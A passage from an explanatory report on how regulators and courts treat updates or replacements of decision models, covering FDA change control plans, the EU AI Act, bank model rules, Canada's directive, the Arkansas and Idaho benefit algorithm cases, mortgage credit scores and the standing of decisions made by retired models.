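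One of the FDA's examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. Its plan requires the new version to reduce them significantly while keeping sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the monitor detects, within a fixed margin of the original device's. A retrained model that meets both conditions can go into use without a new review. If the model can also predict emergencies before they begin, the company must apply again before marketing the monitor for that purpose.

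The FDA wants companies to compare each update with the original device as well as the latest version, so that small losses don't add up. If the allowed loss is two percentage points and every update loses 1.5, the second update would pass a comparison with the first but fail one with the original, because the total loss is three points.

Suppose the applicants in the example are patients, and approval means referring them for treatment. With a margin of three points on sensitivity, the balanced update would pass, although 1,000 patients would get different advice. The stricter update would fail because sensitivity falls by seven points. Overall accuracy would not show either problem, which is one reason the FDA suggests checking that a gain on one measure doesn't hide an unacceptable loss on another.

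The guidance comes closest to addressing churn in a list of questions for companies to consider. One is whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on the updated model, share the new results, and tell patients about clinically meaningful differences. Rerunning the data could reveal the changed decisions in both updates. Other questions are how users will see which version produced a result, whether they can opt out of an update, and whether the company has a plan for returning to a previous version. The FDA doesn't require companies to do any of these things, and not every question applies to every device.

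The plans fit language models poorly when the device maker uses another company's model. The FDA expects a description of the retraining behind each update, but a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic can't describe the retraining of a model that doesn't exist yet. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. According to the law firm Hall Render (2026), the paper recognizes that updates to the underlying model may change such a device. Another firm, Katten, reports that monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own.

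The FDA's discussion paper has not changed the rules. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points out that it is not even draft guidance. Patients, healthcare providers and companies sent hundreds of comments before the comment period ended on 19 October, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). MedTech Dive reports that no medical device now on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

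### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to check that the system meets the Act's requirements (a "conformity assessment") and to repeat the check after a "substantial modification". High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, assessing people's creditworthiness and helping judges apply the law. For these three uses, providers assess their own systems, so they don't normally have to wait for a regulator. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't clearly include permits for heating engineers.

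A change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Neither update in the example alters that purpose, so each is a substantial modification only if it affects compliance.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. A system that is right 90% of the time before and after an update can probably meet the accuracy requirement even if the update reverses a tenth of its decisions. An update that makes the system stricter would be more likely to cause a compliance problem if the provider had declared a separate figure for wrongful refusals in the system's instructions.

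A regulator might still object to the replacement itself. The provider's risk assessment and technical documentation describe the old model, and the Act's preamble lists a change of software architecture among changes that may affect compliance. The Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, but its definition of substantial modification doesn't specify whether replacing one of these models with its successor counts. The Act leaves the practical details to European Commission guidelines.

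An institution could try to avoid the question by planning for replacements in its first assessment. It might specify the tests that any successor must pass, much as a company does in an FDA plan. It is unclear how precisely the institution would have to describe the successor.

The institution also needs to know whether it counts as the provider. It normally does if it builds its own system around a commercial language model and puts that system into service under its own name. It also takes on the provider's duties if it buys a finished system and then makes a substantial modification to it. A benefit office that replaced the model inside a vendor's product could therefore become responsible for the whole assessment.

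The Act's record-keeping duties would help to trace a changed decision, but only for a limited time. High-risk systems must automatically log events, and both providers and the institutions that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if other law requires it. The general logging duty doesn't expressly require logs to record the model version used for each decision. Providers must keep technical documentation, including a description of relevant changes, for ten years. An applicant who complained after a year might therefore be able to learn when the model changed but not which version was used in their case.

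The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these duties until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and credit, and until 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. Institutions should check the current consolidated text before relying on these dates.

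As passed, the Act exempts high-risk systems already in use on the start date until their design changes significantly, which the preamble equates with a substantial modification. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. An institution could lose its exemption by replacing its model, which gives it a reason to keep the old one longer.

### Bank models

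Some European banks, with their supervisor's permission, use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against their loans. The EU's Delegated Regulation 529/2014 determines which changes to those models need the supervisor's approval. It includes thresholds based on the bank's risk-weighted exposure, the sum of its loans with riskier ones counted more heavily. As adopted in 2014, the regulation requires approval if a change lowers the bank's total for credit risk by at least 1.5%, or the total for the loans covered by that model by at least 15%. A 5% fall in the total for those loans requires advance notice.

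These thresholds depend on what the model produces, not on how accurate it is, and they apply only when the total falls. Suppose a model covers loans of equal size and risk, and an update changes one rating in ten. If half of the changed loans are rated riskier and the rest safer by the same amount, the total stays the same and the bank crosses no threshold. If all of them are rated riskier, the total rises and again no threshold applies, although those borrowers may face worse terms.

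If all of the changed loans become safer, the total for the model falls by at most 10%, even if their risk weight drops to zero. That is enough to require notice but can't reach the 15% threshold. The bank would need approval only if the model covered a large enough share of its business:

$$10\%\times\text{share of the bank's total}\geq 1.5\%$$

The share would have to be at least 15%.

The regulation's annex also covers certain kinds of change regardless of their effect on capital, including changes to rating criteria that significantly alter the ranking of borrowers or their distribution across risk grades. The bank defines "significantly". It would detect both updates if it measured how many borrowers changed places and set the limit at 5%, but could miss the balanced one if it compared only the number of borrowers in each grade. The regulation doesn't mention language models, and its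 purpose is to keep banks from holding too little capital, not to protect borrowers from inconsistent decisions.

The American guidance also applies to models that banks use for lending and other business decisions, but it is much less strict about changes. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on 17 April with two other bank regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. The regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that they also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models.

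The 2011 guidance said that banks should validate material changes to their models. The new text says only that the timing and extent of validation vary with several factors, including how often and how much a model changes. Validation means checking that a model performs as expected, partly by comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. A bank would generally consider adjusting or rebuilding a model if its performance "deviates meaningfully from expectations", but an update that keeps accuracy steady gives the bank no such reason.

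In lending, this comparison also misses people who were wrongly refused, because a bank has repayment records only for those who got loans. If the new version wrongly refuses 500 good borrowers, they won't appear in the data, and the bank's remaining loans may even perform better. Running both versions on the same applications would reveal the refusals. The guidance mentions benchmarking against other models as one possible check, so a bank could do this, but it isn't required to.

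This guidance does not apply to language models, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to request information about such models. For now, a lender that replaces a conventional scoring model with a language model gives up nonbinding guidance on the old model and has no guidance specific to the new one.

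### Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Canada's directive is closer to the licensing office's situation. The Treasury Board first issued it in 2019 and has revised it several times. It binds federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions or help officials make them, so a provincial licensing office would be outside its scope. It covers any technology that assists or replaces a human decision-maker's judgment, which includes language models.

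Before putting a system into use, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as more human involvement in decisions. The department must publish the results, review them on a schedule, and update them when the system's functionality or scope changes.

Whether a new model version changes the "functionality" is open to argument. A department could say that the software still assesses applications under the same rule. An applicant could reply that the software now treats work on ships' boilers as irrelevant. The department's position seems more natural if "functionality" means the tasks a system performs, and then neither update would trigger an immediate review.

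The directive also requires scheduled monitoring of outcomes to guard against unintended results, even if nobody regards the new version as a change in functionality. A department that tracked its approval rate would notice the stricter update, because the rate would fall from 70% to 60%. It would notice the balanced update only if it compared individual decisions. Monitoring comes after the switch, so some applicants would already have received refusals. The directive requires bias tests before launch, and these might expose an update that disadvantaged a particular group.

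### Does a new model change an agency's policy?

US administrative law places a more general duty on agencies to explain changes of policy, whatever technology they use. *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) concerned swearing on television. The Federal Communications Commission had previously tolerated isolated expletives, but then found that two live broadcasts of award shows had broken its indecency rules. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the commission had explained this change adequately.

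An agency that changes a policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy. It doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must give a more detailed justification if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy.

Replacing a model could be this kind of silent departure. If the licensing office were a federal agency, it might answer that it had no policy on ships' boilers, that its rule still requires "two years of relevant experience", and that it has only replaced a tool. A new official's stricter reading of a rule also doesn't usually amount to a new agency policy. In a 2025 case about flavored e-cigarettes, the Supreme Court first asked whether the agency had changed an existing policy. An applicant who couldn't show a change would lose at that point.

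But an agency can have a policy without writing it down. In *INS v. Yang* (1996), the Supreme Court recognized that an agency may establish a general policy through a "settled course of adjudication", and that an irrational departure from it may be unlawful. If the old version had approved every applicant with work at sea for two years, the shipmate could argue that the office had settled the question in practice. This argument is stronger for a model than for one official among many, because the model's reading is in effect the office's reading. The office could reply that no senior official ever adopted that reading, and a court might agree. *Fox* did not involve software and doesn't settle the point.

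Under this approach, the number of changed decisions matters less than whether they have something in common. If most of the 1,000 changes concerned work at sea, the update would look like a new policy. If they were scattered across unrelated close cases, there would be no old policy to identify, even though just as many people were affected. The applicant would also have to find the pattern, which is hard for someone who can see only one file.

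A regression test would show officials that the new version no longer counts work at sea, giving the office the awareness that *Fox* requires. They could then restore the old reading or announce the new one with reasons. Those reasons would have to concern boilers or safety, because the fact that the new model gave a different answer would not explain why the office should adopt it.

*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that US law already requires the testing too, because an agency that adopts AI without evaluating it probably violates due process and acts arbitrarily. The paper cites Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, which accused nearly 40,000 people and was wrong in 93% of cases. Courts assessing due process consider the risk that a procedure will wrongly deprive someone of a benefit. If this argument extends to replacements,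 an office could not replace a model without testing the new one, but both updates in the example would still pass an evaluation that measured only the overall error rate.

### Which rules would catch the update

The table applies each rule to the two updates as if that rule covered the institution. For the bank rules, a stricter update is one that rates more borrowers as risky.

| Rule | What triggers the duty | Balanced update | Stricter update | Language models |
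|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | A significant change outside the plan, or failure of its performance tests | Passes the tests | Fails if the plan tests sensitivity | No specific guidance yet |
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | Probably missed, unless replacing the model counts in itself | Much the same, unless the provider declared a rate of wrongful refusals | Covered, but silent on replacing one |
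| EU bank capital rules | A fall in risk-weighted exposure, or certain changes in method or ranking | Missed by the thresholds; the ranking test may catch it | Missed by the thresholds; the ranking test may catch it | Not mentioned |
| US bank guidance | Performance worse than expected | Missed | Probably missed | Excluded |
| Canada's directive | A change in functionality or scope, plus scheduled monitoring of outcomes | Probably missed | Caught by monitoring of approval rates | Covered |
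| *FCC v. Fox* | A change of policy | Caught only if the changes form a pattern | Caught only if the changes form a pattern | Not mentioned, but the duty applies whatever the tool |

Only the ranking test for European banks could make churn itself a trigger, and each bank sets its own limit for that test. A licensing office could voluntarily adopt a similar trigger, such as requiring a senior official to approve any switch that reliably changes more than 2% of decisions or changes a recognizable group of cases in the same direction. Both updates would exceed the 2% limit. The official would have to record which readings of the rule had changed, and why the office accepted the changes, before any applicant received a different answer.

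## Agencies and lenders that replaced their method of assessment

Arkansas replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm, Idaho and the US mortgage industry replaced one formula with another, and the Social Security Administration added software that checks draft decisions written by people. All four changed how they assess people while keeping the same role, and none used a language model.

A formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often two versions of a language model would disagree. But many of the people involved got a different result even though their circumstances hadn't changed. How long an institution takes to fix a bad change of method also depends more on its records, notices and appeals than on the kind of software it uses.

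### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes, pays caregivers to help disabled people in Arkansas wash, dress and eat at home. Nurses used to have wide discretion in deciding how many hours of help each person needed. In 2016, the state began using an algorithm to calculate the hours from answers to an assessor's interview questions.

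In *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, Brown, Richardson and colleagues describe how the change affected Bradley Ledgerwood, a small-town alderman with cerebral palsy whose parents care for him. The state had paid for 56 hours of care a week based on a nurse's assessment. Under the algorithm it paid for 32, a cut of 43%, although his condition had not changed. He and his family began to consider whether he would have to move to a nursing home.

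According to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, a state spokesperson called the new assessment "much more objective", and officials argued that the old system had been open to favoritism. That may be a reason to replace the nurses' judgment, but it doesn't explain why Ledgerwood needed 24 fewer hours of care. Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who helped design the system, accepts that most people can't easily understand the algorithm, but he doesn't see this as a problem and points out that his washing machine isn't simple either. The owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes are clean, though, while Ledgerwood couldn't tell whether 32 hours was a mistake without knowing which answers had lowered the figure.

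Some of the cuts may have been corrections, since two nurses could have given different hours to people with the same needs. Officials also say a substantial share of recipients gained hours. Recipients reply that the state couldn't produce data on either the increases or the cuts. The state could have collected that data before the switch by having nurses and the algorithm assess the same few hundred people. Reviewing every large difference would very likely have revealed a 43% cut.

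Fries says he advises governments to let existing recipients keep their hours or to change them gradually, and that Arkansas didn't listen. If the state had limited each year's cut to 10%, Ledgerwood would have had about 50 hours in the first year and reached 32 only in the sixth, leaving time to find a mistake. Letting people keep their old hours is a form of grandfathering, which US law also uses for veterans' disability ratings when the rating schedule changes. Grandfathering creates its own inconsistency, because a new applicant with Ledgerwood's condition would get only 32 hours.

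The courts stopped the algorithm because of how the state had introduced it, without deciding how many hours of care anyone needed. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that protected Ledgerwood and other plaintiffs. In 2018, a county judge barred use of the algorithm because the state had not properly notified the public of the new rule.

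A separate lawsuit concerned three people whose care the state cut or ended after a computerized assessment. The state did so while their appeals were pending, which left them without help at home for several months. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* reports that the state settled in 2023 and that each of the three received $120,000. The state also agreed to continue benefits automatically during a timely appeal unless the recipient opts out, so it now pays for the disputed care until someone has reviewed the decision. It must also tell Legal Aid regularly how many people have appealed. Those counts could give early warning of a switch to a flawed assessment, which should produce a jump in appeals.

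### Disability budgets in Idaho

Idaho's change was more like a new model version, because the state kept the same kind of formula and altered the numbers in it. Each year, Idaho sets a Medicaid budget for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. An assessor records a person's needs, and software turns the answers into dollars:

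$$\text{budget}=c+\sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here c is a starting sum that is the same for everyone, each x<sub>i</sub> is an answer and each w<sub>i</sub> is the amount that answer adds or subtracts. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives an example from 2011. One woman's budget started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which brought it to $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

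In July 2011, Idaho changed the formula it used to calculate people's budgets, including the starting sum, the weights and which questions counted. Some budgets fell by as much as 42%. The letters telling people about the decrease gave the new amount but no reason for it, according to the legal research service Midpage's summary of a 2015 appeal ruling. When people asked how the state had calculated their budgets, it refused to disclose the formula and called it a trade secret.

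Idaho could have predicted the cuts more easily than Arkansas could. It had recent assessments of its participants, so it could have run the same answers through both formulas, at least where the new formula needed no extra information, and listed everyone whose budget would fall by more than a threshold such as 10%. The court found that the state had never checked whether the new tool was reducing budgets arbitrarily or how many people got too little.

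The data behind the formula were also poor. Idaho started with records from 2009 and 2010 and lost most of them along the way:

| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| Original records | 3,512 |
| Left after the state discarded plainly erroneous ones | About 2,200 |
| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 |
| Complete enough for the software to use | 733 |

The state therefore built the formula on 733 records, 21% of the original set. (The court put the unused share at 66%, apparently counting from the 2,200.) One discarded record listed a budget of $24 million for a single person. Idaho argued that the sample was still statistically significant, but a large sample helps only if the missing records resemble the rest. Here they did not, because a change in record-keeping had left one region substantially underrepresented. The court also reasoned that so many known errors made undiscovered ones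 likely.

Idaho also argued in its defense that the average participant spent less than their budget. The court answered that "averages do not negate specifics". The department itself estimated that the tool gave too little to 10% to 15% of participants, or 360 to 540 people.

The clearest warning about Idaho's budget software came from the state's own staff, who raised 62% of the calculated budgets they reviewed. People with unusually low budgets were probably the most likely to request a review, so 62% isn't the tool's overall error rate. But the rate was high enough to justify examining the tool, and Idaho abolished the reviews instead.

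The appeals that remained were of little use. Managers could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which nobody had defined, and they didn't explain refusals. Hearing officers couldn't change a budget, and they refused to let participants use the assessor's scoring booklet as evidence, even though a few points could alter a budget by thousands of dollars. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator to help them.

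The court held that the tool's unreliability arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits and so violated due process. It ordered Idaho to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly. The state also had to define "health and safety" in writing, give reasons for refusals, let participants use the booklet, and make sure each had someone competent to help with an appeal.

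A department manager testified that the department had always intended to test the tool, but that lawyers had advised it to stop during the lawsuit. Other institutions may get similar advice, since a test that reveals errors can become evidence for the other side. A licensing office would be safer if it made regression testing routine before anyone sued, so that nobody had to decide during a dispute whether to look for errors.

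Under a settlement that the court approved in 2017, Idaho promised a new assessment tool, with a goal of finishing it in about two years. Until it arrived, participants could go back to their budget from before the 2011 change if that was higher. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) reports that the state missed a June 2022 deadline. The state said that the federal Medicaid agency had required it to run the old and new assessments side by side for a time, and that assessing everyone twice would burden participants. The plaintiffs said the agency would have accepted a launch if people new to the program got the higher of the two budgets. The judge saw some merit in the state's wish to avoid running two systems, but faulted it for delaying on its own authority without looking for money to run both.

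The new assessment then failed because its publisher refused to let participants see the user's manual. Lutz reports in *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) that the court told Idaho to either disclose the manual to people who needed it for an appeal or find another vendor. The publisher stopped working with the state. In March 2025, the judge held the department in contempt and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring. The ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) shows that the state was still choosing a tool that September, fourteen years after the original change.

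A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers evaluated the assessment before Idaho chose it, but apparently nobody asked whether the manual was confidential. An office that buys an AI model should ask what it will be allowed to disclose before it signs the contract. It can't publish the model's weights, which would mean little to an applicant anyway, but it needs the right to disclose the prompt, the model's answers about the applicant's file and the results of its tests.

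### Credit scores in mortgage lending

US mortgage lenders kept their old method for decades. They sell many of their loans to two companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which set their fees partly by the borrower's credit score, a number used to predict repayment. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which now also calls itself U.S. Federal Housing, regulates both companies. Its *Credit Scores* explains that they long required scores from a single model, Classic FICO.

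The old model lasted partly because lenders' underwriting software, the fee tables and the rules for mortgage insurers all use its score. A 700 from a new model may not carry the same risk as a 700 from the old one, so each of these needs recalibrating before a lender can switch. There was also no formal process for approving a rival until a 2018 law required FHFA to establish one.

In October 2022, after Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had tested the candidates, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) approved two credit scoring models, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. Both consider rent payments where records exist, and both track a borrower's debts over time rather than at a single date. FHFA considers them better at predicting default. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not begin accepting VantageScore 4.0 until April 2026, and they do not yet accept FICO 10T.

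Inman's *rollout of new mortgage credit scoring models pushed back* (2025) reports that a 2023 timetable had set the retirement of Classic FICO for the fourth quarter of 2025. FHFA dropped that date in January 2025 after lenders and others asked for more time. In November 2025, lenders were still waiting to learn the fees for VantageScore loans and had no historical data for FICO 10T, according to Inman's *Why Fannie Mae And Freddie Mac Still Won't Accept VantageScore 4.0* (2025).

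On 24 November 2026, FHFA announced a new schedule for replacing Classic FICO. Baynes (2026), in *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*, lists a pilot in December 2027, a limited rollout in April 2028, and general use in September 2028, when Classic FICO would be retired. Once (2026), in *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*, notes that these dates are only targets. If FHFA meets them, Classic FICO will have stayed in use for almost six years after FHFA approved its successors, whereas Anthropic usually gives about two months' notice before retiring a model.

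The comparison of old and new results was far better than in Arkansas or Idaho. In July 2024, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published VantageScore 4.0 scores for tens of millions of past loans, going back to April 2013. They did the same for FICO 10T in July 2026. Lenders could see how each new model would have rated loans whose outcomes they already knew. The data cover only loans that the two companies bought, so lenders can't use them to tell which refused applicants a new score would have helped.

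Much of the delay arose because FHFA approved the model before FICO had agreed to release its historical data. FICO agreed only in December 2025, more than three years after the approval. If it had agreed before the approval, the missing data would have been discovered earlier and the timetable could have been more realistic.

The switch still helps some borrowers and hurts others. A lender's executive described people with a Classic FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, a difference that can save them thousands of dollars. But a loan originator said that people with long credit histories, like herself, can score lower on VantageScore. Bolivar (2026) reports in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* that, until October 2026, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the fee. A flat deduction can bring the two scores' averages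 closer together, but it can't make them match for each borrower. Someone with a VantageScore of 708 would still have had 688 after the deduction, well above their Classic FICO score of 642.

Since September 2026, any approved lender has been able to choose either Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0 for each loan, and the same fee table now applies to both. That month, 37% of conventional applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting software included a VantageScore. Two identical borrowers can therefore pay different prices on the same day if their lenders use different scores.

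Lenders may also tend to pick whichever score is higher, which makes borrowers look safer than they are. Suppose each score equals a borrower's true creditworthiness plus an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 20 points. Either score alone is right on average, but the higher of the two is too high by an average of

$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{\pi}}\approx 11\text{ points}$$

The real effect is probably smaller, because both models draw on the same credit files and so share some errors. The cost falls on whoever bears the losses when borrowers default. FHFA says it will introduce measures to limit the risk where appropriate.

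Idaho accepted a similar cost when it let participants keep the higher of two budgets. A licensing office could take the same approach by approving anyone whom either version of its model would approve. No applicant would then lose a permit because of the switch. In the earlier example of a balanced update, approvals would rise from 7,000 to 7,500, and some of the extra permits would probably go to people who couldn't install heating safely. The arrangement would last only until the provider retired the old version.

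### Checks on draft decisions at Social Security

The Social Security Administration kept its human judges and added a check on their work. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes software that checks draft disability decisions for about 30 quality issues. The checks are the same whoever wrote the draft, so an agency could keep a similar set while the people or models that write its decisions change.

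The agency did most of the work before it built the software. Staff who advised the Appeals Council, the agency's last level of appeal, used to write up problems however they liked, which made their analyses hard to compare. The Council replaced its "legally sufficient" standard with a narrower one that requires a decision to be factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and in line with policy. Its members then mapped about 2,000 possible types of decision onto a decision tree and built an electronic form around it. The form recorded why the Council and the courts sent cases back.

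Those records showed which policies caused the most errors and in which hearing offices. Nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Judges had developed shortcuts that usually led to an acceptable result but sometimes skipped a required step. The agency made hundreds of changes to its procedural manual, partly because rule-based software can't check a decision against a vague rule.

The new system mainly affected staff, who had to record their analyses in a standard form, and judges, whose habits became visible. The legal test for disability stayed the same for claimants. The agency had records of past errors before it built the quality checks, so it could compare later decisions with them. It could have started sooner, since researchers had documented wide differences between its judges by 1978, though the agency had no structured data on their causes.

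A licensing office could write its own checks, such as whether every refusal lists the missing requirement and whether the dates of employment add up to the stated total. Adding these checks to a regression test and running them on drafts from both versions of its model would take little extra work. If 3% of the old version's drafts failed and 9% of the new one's did, the office would have a problem to investigate even if the approval rate had stayed the same.

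Such checks would not have helped the shipmate, because a refusal that leaves out work at sea can name the rule and add up the dates as correctly as an approval that includes it. The Social Security checks were also based on mistakes that people make, and a language model may make others, such as citing a certificate that isn't in the file. An office would have to add checks as it discovered new kinds of error. It should then run the full set on the old version's drafts too. Otherwise, the new version would look worse only because the office had become better at finding mistakes.

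### Switches that leave no record

The changes in Arkansas and Idaho are well documented because people sued. Suppose 100 agencies replace a method of assessment, 20 of the switches harm people, and five of those end in court. Someone who read only the case reports would know of five harmful switches and no successful ones. They could wrongly conclude that most switches harm people, or that only five of the 100 did.

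Harm is also less likely to reach a court when the people affected are scattered. Brown and colleagues recount that the Idaho lawsuit began after Richard Eppink, an attorney at the ACLU of Idaho, received many calls from people whose benefits the state had cut. If a new model version wrongly refused twenty applicants across a country, perhaps no lawyer would hear from more than one of them. People who gain from a switch have no reason to sue, so court files contain little about them.

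The best-known figures are extreme and don't show what happened to a typical recipient. Ledgerwood's 43% was one man's cut, and Idaho's 42% was the largest anyone reported. The Idaho case also can't show which failing did the most harm, because bad data, unexplained letters, a secret formula and weak appeals all occurred together. A state with the same faulty formula but a good appeals process might have corrected most of the errors within a year without anyone outside the agency hearing about it.

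## The standing of decisions made by a retired model

Idaho recalculates its disability budgets every year, but a licensing office may never review a refused application. When the office retires a model version, the permits and refusals from that version stay on file. Some applicants will appeal, and others will learn that a newer version would have produced a different decision. The office can leave the old decisions in force, protect people who gained from them, reopen some on limited grounds, or decide them again.

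The right choice depends largely on why the office stopped using the version. A superseded version met the standards of its time, and a newer one took its place. A defective version failed to meet a standard that already applied when it made its decisions, for example by ignoring part of each file.

### Leaving old decisions in force

For forty years, *Chevron* deference required American courts to accept the responsible agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if the judges would have read it differently. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told courts to find the best reading themselves. But it kept the earlier holdings that specific agency actions were lawful, "despite our change in interpretive methodology". A holding's reliance on *Chevron* is not enough reason by itself for the Court to overrule it.

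The government listed seventy Supreme Court cases that relied on *Chevron*, according to the Harvard Law Review. Agencies lost between a quarter and a third of them, so they won about fifty. They also won many more cases in lower courts.

Federal appeals courts disagree about what survived. Setzer's *The Narrow View of Chevron Stare Decisis* contrasts the Ninth Circuit, which still follows the readings of statutes that it upheld under *Chevron*, with the Sixth Circuit, which protects only the particular action that a court upheld. In 2005, the Supreme Court had approved a 2002 decision by the Federal Communications Commission to classify cable internet as an "information service". When the commission tried to regulate internet providers more strictly in 2024, the Sixth Circuit held that the 2005 ruling covered only the 2002 decision and did not control the new case.

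The Sixth Circuit's view preserves almost nothing beyond the result of each case when an agency decides cases one at a time. At the licensing office, the engineer would keep her March permit, but the shipmate couldn't rely on the reading of "relevant experience" behind it. The Ninth Circuit's view would preserve that reading too. Setzer doubts that the Supreme Court intended the Sixth Circuit's narrow view, since it would unsettle areas such as immigration law.

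Even if a reading survives, the agency may not have to keep it. Nash (2025), in *Chevron Stare Decisis in a Post-Loper Bright World*, sets out four possibilities. The agency might be bound to the reading the court upheld, free to adopt any reasonable reading, as before, limited to choosing between the upheld reading and the best one, or allowed any reading between those two. Nash finds problems with all four, partly because agencies would have discretion under some statutes and not others. Nash would prefer to let courts reconsider the old holdings.

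The Fourth Circuit has since raised another possibility, weighing the usual reasons for and against overruling each old decision. According to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Yanez Piedra and Statutory Stare Decisis After Loper Bright* (2026), the Supreme Court had not settled the question by September 2026. A licensing office could avoid a similar dispute by stating, when it retires a model, whether it is preserving only the outcomes of the model's decisions or also the interpretations behind them.

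### Protecting people who gained

The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a published schedule to rate how disabled a veteran is. Under eCFR's *Preservation of disability ratings*, a change to the schedule is not grounds for lowering an existing rating unless medical evidence shows that the disability has actually improved. If a new schedule would give 30% for a condition previously rated at 50%, a veteran who already has the 50% rating keeps it, while a first-time applicant with the same condition gets 30%.

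The rule prevents the department from using the new schedule as its reason to cut a rating. It doesn't establish that the rating was correct under the old schedule. Once a veteran has held a rating for twenty years, however, the department can lower it only by showing fraud, even if the rating was wrong from the start.

A licensing office could adopt the same rule for renewals. If a stricter model version would refuse the engineer, she would keep her permit unless her circumstances had changed. The case for protecting her is weaker than for a veteran, because an overgenerous disability rating costs public money, while an unqualified heating engineer can endanger a household. The office could address that danger by inspecting some of her work before renewing the permit, which would test her competence directly instead of relying on either version's assessment of her experience.

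### Reopening on limited grounds

The Social Security Administration can reopen a final decision for any reason within twelve months of the notice of its initial determination. After that it usually needs "good cause". eCFR's *Good cause for reopening* gives three grounds for disability insurance and other claims under the same part of the law: new and material evidence, a clerical error in computing benefits, or evidence in the file that clearly shows an error on its face. A change of legal interpretation alone is not good cause.

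*Reopening for Good Cause*, part of the Social Security Administration's manual, adds time limits. The agency can normally reopen a decision for good cause for up to four years on insurance claims and up to two on claims for Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for people with little income. If a clerical or obvious error went against an insurance claimant, the agency can correct it at any time. A change of interpretation can justify reopening only within the first twelve months, and only if the new result would favor the claimant.

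A new model version that reads "relevant experience" differently resembles a change of interpretation. Its answer would probably not count as new evidence either, because the manual requires evidence of facts that would have changed the outcome, and the new version only reassesses the same facts. A missing document can count, however. One of the manual's examples is a medical report that a claimant submitted on time but that staff did not attach to the file until the decision was final. If a scanning fault had kept a certificate from reaching the licensing office's model, the applicant would have a similar claim.

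The manual also treats a decision as wrong on its face if the agency applied a law that the Supreme Court later found unconstitutional. The agency therefore treats a change in its own interpretation of a law differently from a ruling that the law was unconstitutional.

### Redoing decisions after a software fault

Forensic laboratories use a program called STRmix to interpret DNA samples that contain material from several people. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the DNA evidence is if a particular person contributed to the sample than if that person didn't. A ratio of one million strongly supports the prosecution, a ratio of one supports neither side, and a ratio of zero excludes the person.

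In December 2014, the Queensland health department noticed that STRmix gave slightly different ratios for the same person depending on whether staff ran an ordinary comparison or a database search. The cause was a coding fault, which the developers corrected within two weeks. *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (Buckleton, Bright and colleagues, 2022) reports that the ratio changed in 23 Queensland cases, and the laboratory issued new statements for them. In another 37 cases, the reported ratio stayed the same, partly because Australian laboratories report nothing above 100 billion.

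Laboratories elsewhere also recalculated old results. STRmix (2016), in a public statement, gives these figures:

| Laboratory | Work covered | Results identified | Statements reissued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic Science South Australia | About 17,000 calculations | 15 | 5 |
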